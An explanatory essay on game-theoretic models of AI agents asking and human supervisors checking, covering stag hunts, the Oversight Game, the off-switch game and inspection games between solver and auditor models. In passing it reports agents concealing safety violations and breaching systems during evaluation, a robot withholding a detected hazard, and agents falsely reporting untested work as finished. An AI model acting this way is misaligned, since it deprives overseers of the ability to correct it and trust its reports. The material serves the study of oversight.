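# Mutual neglect between AI agents and their human supervisors: can rarely asking and rarely checking be a stable, bad outcome?

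## The question and the game theory it needs

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as sending messages, editing files or moving money. Most agents work under a human supervisor. The agent can ask the supervisor to make a decision before it acts, and the supervisor can check what the agent proposes or has done. Asking delays the work, and checking takes attention that the supervisor could spend elsewhere.

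Suppose an AI assistant pays a small firm's invoices. Before sending a payment, it could ask the owner whether it is right, and the owner could read the assistant's log at the end of the day. In practice, the assistant hardly ever asks and the owner hardly ever reads the log. Each habit may be a reasonable response to the other. Asking is pointless if the owner clicks "approve" without looking, and reading a long log is a poor use of her evening if nothing marks the doubtful entries. Yet both might do better if the assistant asked about the few unusual payments and the owner actually checked them.

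Can an agent that seldom asks and a human who seldom checks reach a state that is stable, in that neither gains by changing alone, and bad, in that a better arrangement is possible? We call this state a mutual neglect equilibrium. The agent asks when it hands a decision to the human before acting, and the ask rate is how often it does so. The human checks by spending effort to examine what the agent proposes or did, so clicking "approve" without reading does not count. The check rate is how often the human checks.

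### Players, payoffs and equilibria

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other parties choose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as consisting of two or more players, with a set of strategies and a payoff function for each. A payoff is a number that expresses how a player ranks an outcome. The owner's payoff could be money, and the assistant's could be the score its developers train it on, so we can apply the theory without deciding whether a program wants anything. Different players' payoffs have no common scale, so "better for both" means that each does better by its own measure.

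A best response is a strategy that serves a player best, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, so nobody gains by changing alone. John Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one Nash equilibrium if players may choose at random with fixed probabilities. An equilibrium in which players choose at random is called a mixed equilibrium. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one face of a coin, and one player wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. Whichever faces they show, the loser would have won by showing the other face, so the only equilibrium is for both to show heads with probability one half.

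Nash noted that in a two-person game where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player has the same expected payoff in every equilibrium, but that this need not hold in other games. This matters for neglect because it means one stable state can be worse than another.

### A stag hunt in numbers

The standard example goes back to Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. The philosopher Brian Skyrms assigns payoffs to the outcomes in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2004). The first number in each cell is the row hunter's payoff.

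| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the other hunter goes for the stag, joining in gives 4 and leaving for a hare gives 3, so the best response is stag. If the other goes for a hare, waiting for the stag gives 0 and a hare gives 3, so the best response is hare. Stag/stag and hare/hare are therefore both Nash equilibria. Stag/stag is payoff-dominant, meaning every player does better in it than in the other equilibrium.

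A hunter is rarely sure what the other will do. Let *p* be the probability that the other hunts stag. Hunting stag then yields 4*p* on average and hunting hare yields 3 in any case, so the stag pays only if 4*p* > 3, that is, if *p* is above 3/4. A hunter who thinks the other equally likely to do either expects 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, and takes the hare. This makes hare/hare the risk-dominant equilibrium, the safer one to aim for when a player is unsure of the other. (There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each hunts stag with probability exactly 3/4. It is precarious, since any small shift makes one of the two pure choices better.)

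We can also compare the risks by what a player loses by deviating alone, as van Damme and Carlsson explain in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (1993). A hunter loses 1 by deserting the stag hunt and 3 by deserting the hare hunt. Multiplying the two players' losses gives 1 for stag/stag and 9 for hare/hare, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. Van Damme and Carlsson doubt some theorists' argument that sensible players will reach the better equilibrium anyway because they know they would talk each other into it if they could talk. They imagine a bet that pays you $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and costs you $90,000 if that person declines. You would need to be 90 percent sure that the other person would accept, and they believe many people would hesitate even after talking it over. Their closest example to asking and checking is a team in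 which the safe option is shirking and the risky option is effort, which achieves nothing unless enough others make an effort too.

Learning can also favour the worse equilibrium. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting behaviours from which learning leads to it. In a large population whose members meet at random and drift towards whichever choice has worked better, stag hunting takes over if more than 75 percent hunt stag at the start and dies out if fewer do, so the basin of hare hunting is three times as large. Skyrms shows that if members also make rare random mistakes, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare. Experiments with people and with learning algorithms give less uniform results.

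In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, even though both players prefer it to mutual defection. Repeating the game can change this. In Skyrms's example, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. After each round, the probability of another is 0.6. Two players who cooperate until the other defects earn an average of 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5 each over the whole game. A constant defector who meets such a player averages 4.5, with 3 from the first round and 1.5 from the rest, and two constant defectors average 2.5 each. With these strategies, the repeated game is a stag hunt. Cooperation can be stable, but only between players whose later choices depend on earlier rounds. An agent that keeps no record of past tasks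 cannot play that way by itself.

### The invoice assistant as a stag hunt

Asking and checking can have the same structure. Imagine that the assistant makes 400 payments a month, two of which are wrong, and that each wrong payment costs the owner $60. Examining one payment takes $4 worth of her time, so reading the whole log would cost $1,600 and save $120. But suppose the assistant can flag 20 doubtful payments, including the two wrong ones, and the owner can set aside time to examine 20. If the assistant flags none, she has to pick 20 at random, which prevents $6 of losses on average. The assistant loses 2 points for every payment it holds up with a question and 30 points for every wrong payment that goes out. In the table, the first number is the assistant's score and the second is the owner's result in dollars.

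| | Owner examines 20 | Owner examines none |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant asks about 20** | −40, −80 | −100, −120 |
| **Assistant asks about none** | −57, −194 | −60, −120 |

When the assistant never asks and the owner never examines, neither gains by changing alone, so this state is an equilibrium. If the assistant begins to ask, its payoff falls from −60 to −100, because the owner approves without reading. If the owner begins to examine, the owner's payoff falls from −120 to −194. The state in which the assistant asks and the owner examines is also an equilibrium. It is better for both but riskier. The assistant gains by asking only if the owner examines with a probability above about 70 percent, and the owner gains by setting aside time to examine only if the assistant asks with a probability above about 65 percent.

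The numbers are invented, and different numbers can give a different game. If an examination cost $1 and asking a question lost the agent 1 point, the careful equilibrium would also be the safer (risk-dominant) one, but neglect would still be an equilibrium. A pair that starts in neglect can therefore stay there even when neglect is not risk-dominant.

For a pair of hare hunters to switch to stag, each would have to change a belief about the other, and Skyrms points out that the theory of rational choice does not explain how that happens. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, models one way out, in which a central hunter deals with every other member of a group and revises strategy much less often than they do. If everyone is hunting hare and the central hunter happens to switch to stag, everyone will probably be hunting stag two rounds later. The reverse happens just as easily, and in the long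 run the group spends about half its time in each state. A widely used agent is in a somewhat similar position to the central hunter, since its developer sets one default for thousands of owners and seldom changes it.

### Three things that look like neglect

It is often right for an agent to ask rarely and for its supervisor to check rarely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that effective control need not mean that a person approves every action, because bounded permissions, automated monitoring and tested response procedures can reduce the supervisor's work. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), which models an agent that may ask and a human who may oversee, also starts from the view that constant supervision is prohibitively expensive. In the invoice example, if a wrong payment cost $30 instead of $60, the owner would spend $80 to save $60 even with perfect flags.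 The silent assistant and unread log would then be efficient delegation, although an observer would see the same behaviour as before. The arrangement is neglect only if more asking and checking would be worth more than it costs, and a log of actual behaviour doesn't record that.

Fatigue can also stop an owner from reading, but her attention then fades after the two-hundredth line whatever the assistant does, and a rest or a shorter log restores it. Frequent questions may tire her further, so that more asking leads to less checking, the opposite of the stag hunt. Loss of skill is similar, because an owner who can no longer recognise a false invoice has not chosen to overlook it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) counts the "de-skilling" of people after prolonged AI assistance among the ways humans lose control even though no AI gains it. The causes can combine, since each check takes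 a tired owner more effort, and that may tip a careful pair into neglect.

Concealment differs from pure neglect, in which the log is accurate but nobody reads it. If an agent falsifies its log, or an inspector signs for inspections that never took place, the other side has a false picture of what checking would find, and reading the same record more often may not help. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, published in September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that current training methods can lead agents to knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal their actions. The panel, whose 40 experts work under a mandate from the UN General Assembly, also reported on AI agents that had breached Hugging Face's systems while under evaluation at OpenAI.

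### Bad for whom

In the invoice table, neglect is worse for both players. But a stable state can also suit both players and harm only other people. Suppose the wrong payments took money from the firm's clients, who never noticed. The loss would not appear in the owner's accounts or the assistant's score. Asking and checking would only make the two players worse off, so they would have no better equilibrium to move to. Someone outside, perhaps a regulator or a court, would have to change the payoffs, for instance by making the owner liable. A pedestrian near a self-driving car or a passenger in an airliner can be in the same position as the clients.

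### Passive loss of control

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, distinguishes active from passive loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) restates the distinction. In active loss of control, AI systems circumvent or oppose human oversight. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems because of competitive pressure or strong trust in the systems, and the decisions become so complex or opaque that effective oversight is impractical. The report's 2026 edition devotes its discussion of loss of control to the active kind and describes the passive kind as over-reliance on AI that undermines human control.

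Mutual neglect is one way passive loss of control could come about. Overman and Bayati trace passive loss of control to at least two sources, unwarranted trust in the agent and decisions too complex or too numerous for humans to oversee reliably. Neglect can occur without unwarranted trust. The owner in the example may know that two payments a month go wrong, and she still gains nothing if she alone changes her behaviour and reads the log. Neglect is also not loss of control in every sense. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as people no longer being able to count on steering, limiting or halting an AI system that acts autonomously, and an owner who never opens the log can still switch the assistant off.

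### Three tests

Whether a real case is one of mutual neglect depends on three tests.

*Would either side lose by changing alone?* If the owner would be better off if she started reading tomorrow, her neglect is a mistake or a habit, and good advice might fix it. A case passes the test only if there is evidence that a supervisor who checks more ends up worse off and that an agent's score falls when it asks more.

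*Is there a better arrangement that would also hold?* It must be better for the players or for the people their choices affect, and neither player can gain by dropping it once both have adopted it. Efficient delegation fails this test because nothing better is available, and a one-shot prisoner's dilemma fails it because the better arrangement would not last. Where neglect harms only outsiders, a better arrangement may hold only after somebody changes the payoffs.

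Mutual neglect requires that the agent asks less because the human checks less, and that the human checks less because the agent asks less. Rates of asking and checking that fall together do not prove this, since both could fall because the agent is making fewer mistakes. Better evidence comes from how one side responds when the other changes its behavior, whether by experiment or by accident. Some pairs will respond in the opposite direction. For example, a human who notices that the agent has stopped asking may start to read its log more closely.

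## A model in which the agent may ask and the human may oversee

Overman and Bayati published the Oversight Game in October 2025 and revised it in February 2026. Of the formal models of supervision, it is the closest to the invoice example. It starts with a trained agent that has a base policy, a fixed rule that proposes an action in every situation. At each step, the agent can *play*, which means carrying out the proposed action, or *ask*, and the human can *trust* or *oversee*. Each chooses without seeing the other's choice.

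| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays** | Proposed action goes ahead | Proposed action goes ahead |
| **Agent asks** | Proposed action goes ahead | Human's correction replaces it |

The correction can be a safer action or a shutdown, depending on the version of the game. In the other three cells the proposed action goes ahead, because oversight has an effect only when the agent has asked. Overseeing corresponds to checking, and trusting after a question corresponds to clicking "approve" without reading. Like an owner who keeps an hour free for questions that never come, a human who oversees an agent that plays spends effort without changing the outcome.

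The game moves through a sequence of states, such as positions on a map, and the action carried out affects which state comes next. A player's policy is a rule for choosing in each state. Its value is the total reward the player can expect from the current state onward, with later rewards counting for less. In the version Overman and Bayati use most, both players receive the same reward. It falls by a large amount each time an unsafe action goes ahead, and by a small amount each time the agent asks or the human oversees. Game theorists call this a team game. Neither player can gain at the other's expense, so if neglect is stable here, a conflict of goals cannot be the cause.

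### The off-switch game

The model descends from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a one-step game about whether a robot would leave its own off switch working. The robot moves first. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility, but only the human knows what the action is worth to her.

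Suppose the action is worth 10 to the human with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, while switching off is worth 0. Acting at once yields 4 on average. Waiting yields 8, because she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human decides correctly, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes.

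Mutual neglect does not arise in that model, because the human answers after seeing the announcement and answering carries no penalty for her. But the paper also considers a human whose answer has nothing to do with the action's worth. If she lets the robot proceed with probability *p* whatever it proposes, the robot never gains by waiting. When *p* is 1, as when she approves without reading, waiting and acting have the same result, and even a tiny penalty for asking would make it better for the robot to act without asking. The paper's example of a supervisor not worth consulting is a toddler alone in an autonomous car.

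Other papers have varied the human's side of the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the game to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice then depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models a human of limited rationality who sends the agent messages about her preferences, and studies how the cost of those messages changes the best strategies.

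Overman and Bayati have the agent and the human choose simultaneously, penalize both asking and overseeing, and let the game run over many states. They also drop the agent's uncertainty about what the human wants, so it asks only because the rewards make asking worthwhile. They recover the off-switch game as a special case by allowing a single decision, limiting the human's correction to permission or shutdown, and requiring the human always to oversee, which rules out neglect.

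### Why neglect is an equilibrium

If the agent plays in every state and the human trusts in every state, neither can gain by changing alone. The proof uses Overman and Bayati's rules but does not come from their paper.

Suppose first that only the agent changes its behavior, asking in any number of states while the human keeps trusting. Each proposed action still goes ahead, so the probabilities of all later states stay the same and unsafe actions happen just as often. The only difference is the penalty for asking, so the agent's value cannot rise, and it falls if the agent asks in any state it actually reaches.

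The human is in the same position. Overseeing affects only an agent that has asked, and this agent never asks. If she starts to oversee, she uses up attention without changing any action or state.

The size of the penalty for unsafe actions doesn't affect the equilibrium, even if it rises from 50 to 50 million, because neither player can avert any harm alone. But if the cost of either asking or overseeing is zero, the player who would bear that cost can switch without losing anything, so the equilibrium is only weak.

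### Shared and private costs

Whether this equilibrium is a bad one depends on what oversight is worth. Consider a single risky step, in which asking costs *a*, overseeing costs *h*, and a correction averts expected harm *B*. With a shared reward, the payoffs relative to neglect are as follows. (These payoff calculations, and the later ones about thresholds and starting points, are likewise worked from the rules and do not come from the paper.)

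| | Human oversees | Human trusts |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent asks** | *B* − *a* − *h* | −*a* |
| **Agent plays** | −*h* | 0 |

If the human oversees, the agent's best response is to ask when *B* is greater than *a*. If the agent asks, the human's best response is to oversee when *B* is greater than *h*. So ask/oversee is a second equilibrium when *B* exceeds both *a* and *h*, but it is better than neglect only when *B* exceeds *a* + *h*. With *a* = 3, *h* = 6 and *B* = 8, a pair could also get stuck in ask/oversee, where *B* − *a* − *h* = −1, when it would do better to stop.

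The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the losses from each player deviating alone. From ask/oversee, the pair loses *B* − *a* if the agent deviates and *B* − *h* if the human does. From neglect, it loses *a* if the agent deviates and *h* if the human does. Ask/oversee is therefore risk-dominant when (*B* − *a*)(*B* − *h*) > *ah*, which simplifies to *B* > *a* + *h*. This is also the condition for ask/oversee to be the better equilibrium, so with a shared reward the better equilibrium is always risk-dominant.

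In practice, each side usually bears only the burden of its own action. A question may lower the agent's score without any loss to the human, while a check takes only the human's time. The two may also value the averted harm differently, at *B*<sub>A</sub> for the agent and *B*<sub>H</sub> for the human. Let *a* = 3, *B*<sub>A</sub> = 5, *h* = 6 and *B*<sub>H</sub> = 10. The first number in each cell is the agent's payoff.

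| | Human oversees | Human trusts |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent asks** | 2, 4 | −3, 0 |
| **Agent plays** | 0, −6 | 0, 0 |

Both players prefer ask/oversee to neglect. But the agent gains by asking only if the human oversees with a probability above *a*/*B*<sub>A</sub> = 3/5, and the human gains by overseeing only if the agent asks with a probability above *h*/*B*<sub>H</sub> = 6/10. Both thresholds are 60 percent, so a player who thinks the other is equally likely to neglect or not will stay in neglect. The product of the two players' deviation losses also favors neglect, since it is 3 × 6 = 18 there and 2 × 4 = 8 for ask/oversee.

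In general, neglect is risk-dominant when *a*/*B*<sub>A</sub> + *h*/*B*<sub>H</sub> is greater than 1, while both players prefer ask/oversee as long as each ratio is below 1. When both conditions hold, neglect is worse for both players but safer. The invoice example easily meets both conditions, with thresholds of about 70 and 65 percent. Under a shared reward, the two conditions can't hold together, because each player counts the other's cost as its own and ask/oversee is the better equilibrium only when the benefit covers both costs.

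### What the theorems leave open

Overman and Bayati prove their first result for Markov potential games. Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define these as games with a single function, the potential, that changes by the same amount as a player's value whenever that player alone changes policy. Each player's value is therefore the potential plus a remainder that depends only on the other players' policies. In a team game, the potential is the shared value and the remainders are zero.

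Theorem 1 concerns an agent that switches from asking to playing in one state while the human's policy stays fixed. If the switch does not lower the agent's value, it does not lower the human's value either. The agent's remainder does not depend on its own policy, so any gain in the agent's value equals the rise in the potential. The human's value changes by that rise plus the change in the human's remainder. Overman and Bayati's ask-burden assumption is that this remainder does not fall when the agent asks less. They extend the result to a series of such switches.

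But if the human always trusts, questions change nothing and only reduce the payoffs, so both players gain each time the agent stops asking. Theorem 1 holds at each of these steps, but together they lead to neglect. With a shared reward and *a* = 1, *h* = 2 and *B* = 10, the payoff rises from −1 to 0 when the agent stops asking. It would be 7 if the agent asked and the human oversaw. Theorem 1 does not cover that comparison because it holds the human's policy fixed.

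According to Theorem 2, the team game has a safe equilibrium if there is at least one pair of policies under which no unsafe action ever goes ahead. The equilibrium is the safe pair with the lowest cost of asking and overseeing. Neither player can lower this cost alone while keeping the pair safe, because that would produce a safe pair with a cost below the minimum. Since the shared reward among safe pairs is minus the oversight cost, neither player can raise the reward by switching to a policy that keeps the pair safe.

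This is an equilibrium only among safe policies. When the base policy is dangerous, neglect lies outside that set, so the theorem doesn't show whether a pair already in neglect would leave it. Overman and Bayati also give a condition under which a large enough penalty makes every policy pair with the highest possible shared reward safe. However, two players who each adjust only their own policy may not reach such a pair.

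The result on learning also doesn't guarantee that the players reach a good equilibrium. Leonardos and colleagues study policy gradient, a method in which each player adjusts the probabilities of its actions in the direction that raises its own expected reward. They prove that if all players do this independently in a Markov potential game, they reach an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing alone. The number of steps needed grows in proportion to 1/ε², or 1/ε⁶ if the players have to estimate the direction from samples. But a game may have several equilibria, and they note that these can differ in value. When the agent rarely asks and the human rarely oversees, asking and overseeing both lower the reward, so learning pushes both players back towards neglect.

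The potential can even be highest at the worse equilibrium. The private-cost example is a *weighted* potential game, in which a player's gain must be multiplied by a constant to equal the change in the potential. With weights of 1/5 for the agent and 1/10 for the human, the potential is 0 at neglect, −0.6 when only one of them makes an effort, and −0.2 at ask/oversee, even though both players are better off at ask/oversee than at neglect. Leonardos and colleagues show that policy gradient reaches an equilibrium in weighted potential games too, but this result again doesn't determine which one.

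### Two experiments

Overman and Bayati first tested the game on a 10-by-12 grid. They trained a base policy to reach a goal along dirt paths, then froze it and placed lava across the paths in three places. Left alone, the frozen policy walked through all three. The human in the model could recognise danger but did not know the best way round it, so a correction was a random safe move. The penalty was 50 points for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing.

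The two players learned by independent policy gradient for 5,000 rounds. At first, the agent asked and the human oversaw about half the time. Violations fell from about 15 percent to zero within the first 2,500 rounds. By the end, the players had reached an equilibrium in which each intervened in 28.2 percent of steps, mostly near the lava.

At these costs, however, the players were very unlikely to end in neglect. One step into lava can be treated as a game of its own, with *B* = 50 and *a* = *h* = 0.1. Each player then gains by making an effort if the other does so with a probability above 0.1/50, or 0.2 percent. If both start with the same rate of intervention, they drift into neglect only from a rate below 0.2 percent, and these two started near 50 percent. (If they start at different rates, the simplest kind of gradient learning ends in neglect when the two rates add up to less than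 0.4 percent.) This one-step approximation ignores moves that only lead towards lava, but those would have to matter a great deal to change this conclusion. The result is also consistent with *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games*, according to which the risk-dominant strategy has the larger basin of attraction in symmetric games with two players and two strategies.

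In a second version of the gridworld, each question lowered the agent's own payoff by 0.05 and each act of oversight lowered the human's by 0.5. The players again learned to avoid all the lava. The agent ended up asking in about 40 percent of steps and the human overseeing in about 32 percent, so the agent asked and the human let the action through in at least roughly 8 percent of steps. The ratios *a*/*B*<sub>A</sub> and *h*/*B*<sub>H</sub> add up to about 1 percent, far below the 100 percent at which neglect becomes risk-dominant.

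The theoretical guarantee is weak in this version. Overman and Bayati prove that when each player's reward differs from a common one by at most κ, if the agent gains by switching from asking to playing, the human's value falls by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which rewards shrink with each step of delay. With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the factor they used to train the base policy, the bound is 200, four times the penalty for entering lava.

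The other experiment used language models. Overman and Bayati started with ToolEmu, a collection of 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email or a payment service. Each scenario contains some ambiguity or risk. They had a language model turn each one into a small decision problem, usually with seven to ten states, two or three of them risky. They then trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter model, one as the agent and one as the human. The copies learned separately but received the same reward. They trained on 114 scenarios and were tested on the other 30.

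| Average over 10 runs | Agent asks | "Human" oversees |
|---|---|---|
| **Risky states** | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| **Safe states** | 3.9% | 2.7% |

The average reward on the test scenarios rose from about −20 to 8.4. Coordination at the risky states was nearly perfect in every run, with rates never below 97.9 percent. Results varied more at safe states, where the agent asked 19.3 percent of the time in one run.

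One scenario shows how bad neglect would have been. A user hosting a party tells the assistant to give everyone invited by email access to a smart lock, starting at 8 PM. The assistant could misread the guest list or, since the user gave no end time, leave the guests with permanent access. The first error has a probability of 0.80 and the second 0.75, and either one subtracts 40 points from the reward. Asking and overseeing each reduce the reward by 3 points. Overman and Bayati calculate an expected reward of about 21 if the pair intervenes only at these two steps, and −32 if it never does. Yet at −32 neither player has a reason to change its behavior alone. If only the agent began to ask at the two risky steps, or only the human began to oversee them, the expected reward would fall to −38.

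The basin of neglect is larger here than in the gridworld. At the first risky point, *B* is roughly 0.80 × 40 = 32, so each player needs the other to make an effort with a probability above about 9 percent. Across the scenarios' risks and penalties, this threshold ranges from about 6 to 24 percent. But both models were instructed to choose caution when an action was risky or ambiguous, and at the risky states they started at around 85 percent, far above the threshold.

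The experiments show that two learners can find the careful equilibrium from a cautious start, but not what would happen to a pair that had already stopped asking and checking. The appendix also describes the ten runs as "all 10 successful training runs", so it is unclear whether there were others and how they ended. No people took part, and Overman and Bayati leave tests with real overseers to future work. A person who finds overseeing tedious may have a much higher *h* than the fixed 3 points used for the model.

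### A question the human does not act on

In the Oversight Game, both players know the rewards and the risks. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), by contrast, only the human knows how much she values each outcome, and only the agent knows whether its proposal is sound.

In the main example, a warehouse robot is about to pull an item from a high shelf when its sensors detect a partly collapsed bracket, which the operator on the floor cannot see. A fast retrieval is worth 430 to her if the rack is sound and −840 if it is not. She puts the probability of a hazard at 30 percent, so she expects 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let the robot proceed. If she doesn't treat a question as evidence of danger, she would let it proceed even after being asked. In that case, since asking lowers the payoff by 100, the robot's best response is to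 stay silent and go ahead despite the hazard it has detected.

She would intervene only if she thought the probability of a hazard was above 430/1,270, or about 34 percent. Her estimate is 30 percent, so a question would raise it past that threshold if the robot were at least 1.2 times as likely to ask when there is a hazard as when there is none. Suppose both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. A question then raises her estimate to 100 percent, and she stops the robot. The robot is not sure what she values and thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that she wants a stop, but asking benefits the pair whenever that chance is above 100/840, or about 12 percent. The average gain over never asking is 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96.

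Tong also changes when oversight reduces the human's payoff. It does so only if the agent has asked and she then oversees, so she loses nothing by being willing to respond while the agent is silent. Neglect is still an equilibrium, since the agent loses by asking a human who will trust it anyway. But it is only weakly stable, because the human can decide to take questions seriously without losing anything, and the agent then gains by asking. A real workplace is more like Tong's game if the human only has to open a message when one arrives, and more like Overman and Bayati's original game if she has to keep part of the evening free in advance.

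When the situation repeats, the failure can also correct itself. With a faulty bracket, 90 percent of retrievals end in a toppled stack or a dropped item, and with a sound rack none do, so the operator would soon learn of a fault from the accidents. But this way of learning is destructive, and it works only if she can see the harm. Alternatively, the robot can ask even though she will ignore the first question, provided that she takes it into account next time. The pair then loses 100 and suffers the first accident, but makes better decisions later. Tong shows that in the long run this is better than never asking if the chance that she wants a stop exceeds the earlier 12 percent divided by the discount factor, so greater patience lowers the threshold.

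### If the human can intervene unasked

The proof that neglect is stable relies on the rule that oversight has no effect on an agent that plays, but many supervisors can stop an agent that has not asked. Suppose instead that overseeing a silent agent averts a share *f* of the harm that overseeing after a question would avert. In the invoice example, *f* is 5 percent, because examining 20 random payments saves $6 a month and examining the 20 flagged ones saves $120.

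The private-cost example has *a* = 3, *B*<sub>A</sub> = 5, *h* = 6 and *B*<sub>H</sub> = 10. The human now gains by overseeing a silent agent if 10*f* is greater than 6, so neglect stops being an equilibrium once *f* exceeds 60 percent. But unasked oversight also weakens the agent's reason to ask, because it averts some of the harm anyway. If the human always oversees, the agent asks only if 5(1 − *f*) is greater than 3, which means *f* must be below 40 percent.

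| Share of harm averted unasked | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 40% | Ask/oversee, and neglect |
| 40% to 60% | Neglect only |
| Above 60% | Agent never asks, human always oversees |

A moderate ability to intervene therefore makes matters worse in this example. Between 40 and 60 percent, both players would still prefer ask/oversee to neglect, but the agent would stop asking and leave the human to find the errors unaided. The human would then stop overseeing because the search is not worth her time. Since ask/oversee would not hold in this range, neglect is no longer a mutual neglect equilibrium. Above 60 percent, the human does all the work.

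Even a weak ability to intervene changes how confident each side must be in the other. At *f* = 20 percent, the human needs to be only 50 percent confident that the agent will ask, down from 60, but the agent needs to be 75 percent confident that she will oversee, up from 60. The two thresholds add up to 125 percent instead of 120, which makes neglect slightly safer.

Lower costs reverse the result. If asking cost the agent 1 and overseeing cost the human 3, the human would gain by overseeing a silent agent once *f* exceeded 30 percent, and the agent would keep asking until *f* reached 80 percent. Between those values, ask/oversee would be the only equilibrium. As with risk dominance, the result depends on whether *a*/*B*<sub>A</sub> + *h*/*B*<sub>H</sub> is below or above 1. If the sum is below 1, there is a range of *f* in which the human's power to intervene unasked makes ask/oversee the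 only equilibrium. If it is above 1, that power instead makes neglect the only equilibrium over some range of *f*.

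## Models in which the agent gains by cutting corners

In the Oversight Game, both players lose when an unsafe action goes ahead. But an agent can also gain from an action its supervisor would object to. A coding agent scored on finished tasks gains by reporting a program as finished without testing it, and an invoice assistant scored on speed gains by paying a bill without checking it against the order.

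Game theorists model this conflict as an inspection game. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) applies it to thieves and police officers. An agent that cheats gains *g* but loses *p* as punishment if the inspector checks. The inspector loses *k* by checking and gains a reward *r* if the check uncovers cheating. Here *p* > *g* and *r* > *k*. The first entry in each cell is the agent's payoff.

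| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cheats** | *g* − *p*, *r* − *k* | *g*, 0 |
| **Agent complies** | 0, −*k* | 0, 0 |

If the agent complies and nobody checks, the agent can gain *g* by cheating. Once it cheats, the inspector can gain *r* − *k* by checking. Once the inspector checks, the agent does better to comply. Each check then loses the inspector *k*, so the inspector stops and the cycle starts again. One player would gain by changing alone in each of the four cells, including the one that looks like neglect, where the agent cheats and nobody checks.

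The only equilibrium is mixed. The agent cheats with probability *k*/*r*, which makes checking and not checking equally good for the inspector. The inspector checks with probability *g*/*p*, which makes cheating and complying equally good for the agent. Each player's rate therefore depends only on the other player's payoffs. A harsher punishment makes the inspector check less often but doesn't change how often the agent cheats. The political scientist George Tsebelis drew this conclusion, now known as the paradox of penalties, around 1990.

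### A solver and an auditor

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the inspection game to a pair of AI models. A solver answers a question, and an auditor decides whether to send the answer to a more expensive review. An answer is misaligned if, for example, it is persuasive but wrong. The solver gains from misaligned answers only in the sense that training makes them more likely, because ordinary training on human approval can favor a plausible guess over an admission of ignorance.

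The solver's reward is lower if a review finds its answer misaligned, and the size of that drop is the penalty gap. The auditor earns a reward for each catch, bears a cost for each audit, and bears a further cost if the audited answer turns out to be aligned (a false positive). In the mixed equilibrium,

- alignment rate = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-positive cost)
- audit rate = gain from misalignment / penalty gap

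In an example with invented numbers, the auditor gains 1 for catching misalignment and loses 0.2 for each audit and 0.3 for each false positive, while the agent gains 0.2 from misalignment. The alignment rate is then 0.8/1.3, or about 62 percent. At that rate, the auditor breaks even on average, gaining 0.38 per audit from catches and losing 0.18 on false positives and 0.2 on the audit itself. The table shows what happens when the penalty gap doubles.

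| Penalty gap | Audit rate | Alignment rate | Answers both misaligned and unaudited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 62% | 31% |
| 2 | 10% | 62% | 35% |

The solver behaves no better under the harsher penalty, and more of its bad answers get through. Doubling the auditor's catch reward to 2 works better. With the penalty gap still at 1, the alignment rate rises to 78 percent and the audit rate stays at 20 percent.

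Agarwal and colleagues point out that learning does not generally settle at this equilibrium. Rauhut and Junker simulated 1,000 agents and 1,000 inspectors, each choosing the best response to the average of their experience so far. The rates of cheating and checking swung around the equilibrium values, and only their long-run averages matched the prediction. An observer who saw only a period of much cheating and little checking could mistake a passing phase for a stable state.

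### When a catch is not worth an audit

Unchecked misbehavior is unstable except when a catch is worth no more to the auditor than an audit costs. In that case, the auditor has no reason to audit even a solver that always misbehaves, so the solver has no reason to stop. With a catch reward of 1 and an audit cost of 1.2, the auditor loses 0.2 even when a catch is certain. The owner in the invoice example is in the same position as long as the assistant flags nothing, because examining random payments costs her more than it saves.

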